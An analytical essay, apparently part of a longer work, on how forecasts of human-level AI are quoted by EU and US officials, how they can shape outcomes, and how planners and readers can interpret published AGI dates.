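Officials have quoted dates for human-level AI in a budget speech and in congressional hearings, often taking them from the heads of technology companies. Survey medians and scenario dates also reach governments second-hand, through reviews such as RAND's. When these dates are repeated, they can be separated from the definition of the milestone, the range of the forecast or when it was made.

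### A date in the European budget debate

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*. She complained that the EU had allocated 90% of the current budget in advance, in 2019 and 2020, and gave AI as one example of how much had changed since. When the EU negotiated that budget, she said, "we thought" AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but now "we expect this to happen already next year".

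The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out where the new date came from. According to Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, the Commission eventually supplied statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In November the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. The letter had 73 signatories on the first day, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later, according to Shrishak and Birhane (2025) in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. It called the executives' statements marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology" (reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání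 (4)*).

The Commission's reply was more cautious than the speech. In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. The spokesperson added that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

Von der Leyen gave no source for 2050 either. The surveys of AI researchers available when the EU designed its budget gave dates of about 2060. The closest match is Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050, but that was for transformative AI. If the Commission had compared one edition of ESPAI with the next, the date would have moved 13 years, from 2060 to 2047. In its own comparison the date moved 24 years, probably in part because the newer date came from different people.

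The three executives were not independent sources either. Each gains if investors expect advanced AI soon, and Nvidia sells chips to AI companies.

The scientists' letter was less convincing in calling the claim inaccurate. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics, so "approach human reasoning" describes the year reasonably well, though the phrase is too vague to test. People with a financial interest can still be right, and Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The scientists' complaint about sourcing is still valid, because the Commission could not have known in May 2025, from the statements alone, what AI would do in 2026.

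She then said that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That is a reason for flexibility on any timeline, so her argument did not depend on the date.

Officials may also consult the same chatbots as everyone else. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that the Commission's reply to a request for documents included at least one link generated by ChatGPT.

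### Dates in Congress

At a House hearing in 2023, Representative Ro Khanna told three AI experts that Elon Musk had said AGI was five to six years away, and asked for their own estimates. All three expected it to take longer, according to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*. Khanna handled the date well by naming its source and inviting disagreement.

Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a Senate hearing in 2024 that AGI was no longer a distant prospect and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", as TIME reported. Listeners could not tell whether that prediction was typical. ESPAI's most recent published forecast date at the time was 2047.

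In May 2025 Altman reminded the Senate Commerce Committee that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman had told it in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to testify before Senate committee on AI* quotes Altman as "now confident" that OpenAI would reach AGI. His written testimony, published by the committee, predicted that AI agents would help to run businesses in 2025, and said that AI might bring a wave of scientific breakthroughs in 2026 and raise productivity through robotics in 2027. Brockman's range, 2026 to 2116, was too wide to plan around, though senators could see from it how little anyone knew. Progress since 2016 justified a narrower forecast, but OpenAI also had a reason to sound confident, because the committee's decisions affect it.

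News coverage can make one forecast look like several. Croxton's November 2026 article about experts expecting superintelligence as soon as the following year appeared on both Nextgov/FCW and Defense One, which cover American government technology and defence. An official who reads both sites would have seen the same article twice.

RAND's review, whose first recommendations are mainly for US agencies and Congress, cites both a survey median and a scenario writer's date. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues presented 2047 as the result of the most recent large survey, although researchers had answered that survey in October 2023. They also wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. This seems to repeat the newspapers' mistake of comparing his old most likely year with his new median.

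They also state that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections has narrowed. This is hard to reconcile with forecasts made in 2026, which range from 2027 to 2050, or with their own remark that the positions they review imply timelines of anywhere from months to decades. Even if the gap had narrowed, that would not be reassuring, because herding would also narrow it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

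Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity to mean that forecasts can alter the events they describe. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The chip industry built its 1994 technology roadmap around the law, and firms planned their research to keep up with it. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Forecasters who predicted that the trend would continue were right partly because the industry used their forecast as a schedule.

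A date for AGI could work similarly. Suppose a milestone needs another $2 trillion of research spending, however quickly companies spend it. If investors expect to wait ten years, they provide $200 billion a year and the milestone arrives in ten years. If they expect it in five years because of a famous forecast, they provide $400 billion a year and it arrives in five. Either forecast comes true if investors believe it. In reality, money cannot speed up every part of research, so the effect would be smaller.

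Competition strengthens the effect. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Sarma and colleagues, whereas Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade. Spending on that scale suggests that executives expect a great deal from AI, but some may be investing mainly because they fear that a rival will get there first. Governments can have the same fear. Combs reports that groups like the ICCL accuse technology executives of promoting the idea of a race between countries. Shrishak and Birhane note that the Commission's plan for AI expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Officials who build data centres partly because they expect AGI may bring it closer.

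Forecasts can also delay AGI by prompting regulation. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI in 2027, governments take the warning seriously and restrict development, and AGI arrives in 2032. Her forecast will look five years too early, even if it was right about what would have happened without the restrictions. Scoring forecasters by the outcome alone would then penalise her for persuading governments to act.

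Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating their assumptions, as the AI Futures Project did in August 2026 when its members agreed to forecast the fastest feasible development. Sarma and colleagues want organisers to also ask forecasters how the date would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. They argue that officials make little use of forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a probability alone whether a policy would change it.

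### Planning for several dates

RAND mainly advises using forecasts as scenarios instead of planning around a single year. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, focusing on scenarios that are plausible, would matter greatly and are missing from existing plans. They think the difference between 2027 and 2030 matters little in practice.

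In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A government that needs two years to pass a law would act very differently with one year's notice than with four. The war games support planning for more than one date, because a plan based on a single date also adopts the definition of AGI behind that date and the lead time it implies.

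Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to decide in advance which observations should make them reconsider. Two examples they give are AI systems completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Either should prompt planners to revise scenarios in which AGI is far away. But they warn against having such observations trigger a policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and exhausted tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

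The November 2026 findings about Anthropic show how hard a trigger can be to apply. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent speed-up in the company's progress. That figure is a share of the acceleration, not of the research that AI has automated, so it doesn't establish whether the company has passed RAND's 50% mark. Outside officials couldn't work that out from the redacted public version either. A usable trigger therefore needs an agreed measure and someone with enough access to check it. Sarma and colleagues call on companies to develop standard ways of tracking how much of their research AI does, but expect competition to make them reluctant to share the results.

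The third part of the advice is to match the timing of each policy to the kind of evidence that bears on it.

| Policy area | When to act | What to prepare beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When tests show that a dangerous capability exists, even if no one can buy the system | Access to unreleased models and staff able to test them |
| Research, infrastructure and training of specialists | Continuously, whatever the timeline | Nothing separate, since stopping and restarting is costly |
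| Jobs and welfare | When job losses, wages or productivity visibly change | Benefits and retraining schemes, which take years to set up |

None of these decisions requires agreement on a date. Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports broad agreement at a meeting of experts and two members of Congress that increasingly capable AI could pose serious risks, even though timelines are uncertain and the meaning of AGI is disputed.

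The approach works less well if the earliest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend could not be finished in time if human-level AI arrives by 2029. Yearly reviews would also be too slow. The *International AI Safety Report*, an annual scientific assessment, needed two updates in autumn 2025 alone.

### Doubt as an excuse for delay

Officials could take the weaknesses of expert agreement as a reason to wait. If a thousand correlated forecasts carry about as much information as five independent ones, officials might decide to ignore all thousand until the experts have better evidence.

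A planner who learns that forecasters share errors should be less certain of their date in both directions. Suppose she expects AGI around 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. On a bell curve, the chance that it arrives before 2030 is about 2%. If she then learns that the forecasters copied one another and doubles the standard deviation to ten years, the chance rises to 16%. Her lower confidence in the consensus gives her more reason to prepare for an early date. Someone whose central date is 2028 should likewise give more weight to late dates. Doubt alone does not justify moving the central date later, and recent near-term forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred.

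Policymakers who wait for experts to agree may also wait indefinitely. Sarma and colleagues expect that experts may keep disagreeing until events settle the question. For decades, climate scientists gave governments much the same wide range for climate sensitivity, and governments still negotiated treaties.

Acting early has drawbacks too. Money spent on distant dangers is not available for present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody can count the research that regulation discouraged, and that a small chance of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any precaution. Shrishak and Birhane make a related complaint about "speculation-based policies". They cite the electricity that data centres use and a Commission chatbot project expected to cost about €7 million over three years. These examples have little to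 do with timelines, though, since the value of a chatbot for civil servants does not depend on when AGI arrives.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, only 5% of the foreign policy specialists surveyed expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, reacting only to events is a greater danger than trusting forecasts too much.

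### How to read a published date

A reader who meets a consensus date can learn a good deal by checking a few things about it.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Who answered? | "Experts" may be AI researchers, economists or diplomats |
| What did they forecast, and on what assumption? | People can name the same year for different events |
| Had they seen other people's numbers? | Later answers may repeat earlier ones |
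| How many separate sources lie behind the date? | Several articles may quote one survey |
| How wide is the spread? | A median can hide opposite opinions |
| What has happened since? | The answers may predate important news |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a date of 2050. Because the panel included economists, policy specialists and computer scientists, the date is less likely to reflect the habits of a single profession. For the same reason, "AI researchers expect AGI in 2050" would misreport the panel's forecast.

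The panel forecast the date of a future vote by its own members about a commercial system, so the technology could exist some years earlier. It did not forecast when AI would meet any of the definitions of AGI in METR's comparison, which include systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and systems that generate $100 billion in profit.

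The panel's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel's figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The conditional forecast rises from 50% in 2050 to 100% in 2100, so it would pass 62.5% in about 2062 if it rose evenly, or some years earlier if it rose faster at first, as is more likely. This is only an approximation, because it combines the medians of two separate questions. But for planning purposes, the year by which the panel thinks AGI more likely than not is in the 2050s or early 2060s.

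Copying within the panel is unlikely to explain the answer. The institute had not yet repeated any question about when AGI would arrive, so panellists had no earlier panel date to follow, but they could easily have read other forecasts, including ESPAI's.

Readers can easily overcount the sources behind similar forecasts. The panel's experts said 2050, its superforecasters said 2047 and ESPAI's respondents said 2047. The first two dates come from the same survey, whose participants could draw on the same public evidence. ESPAI's date is for a different milestone and was about two and a half years old when the panel answered. A reader who wants independent support for 2050 would do better to look for a forecast based on different evidence than for one with a similar year.

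Readers need the range of answers as well as the median, because the median doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. The two groups' medians were close, but disagreement within each group was wide when the panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that AGI will not arrive this century, which makes 2050 a much less precise forecast than it sounds.

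The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz collected many people's revised dates after that report, but these are mostly reactions to one piece of news rather than separate reasons to abandon 2050. The panel's near-term forecasts have also tended to predict slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to lean towards an earlier date, though errors about next year's test scores may not carry over to a date 24 years away.

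With these corrections, "experts expect AGI by 2050" becomes "in spring 2026, one mixed panel's answers implied about a 40% chance that, by 2050, most of its members would recognise a commercial AI as better than leading professionals at non-physical work."
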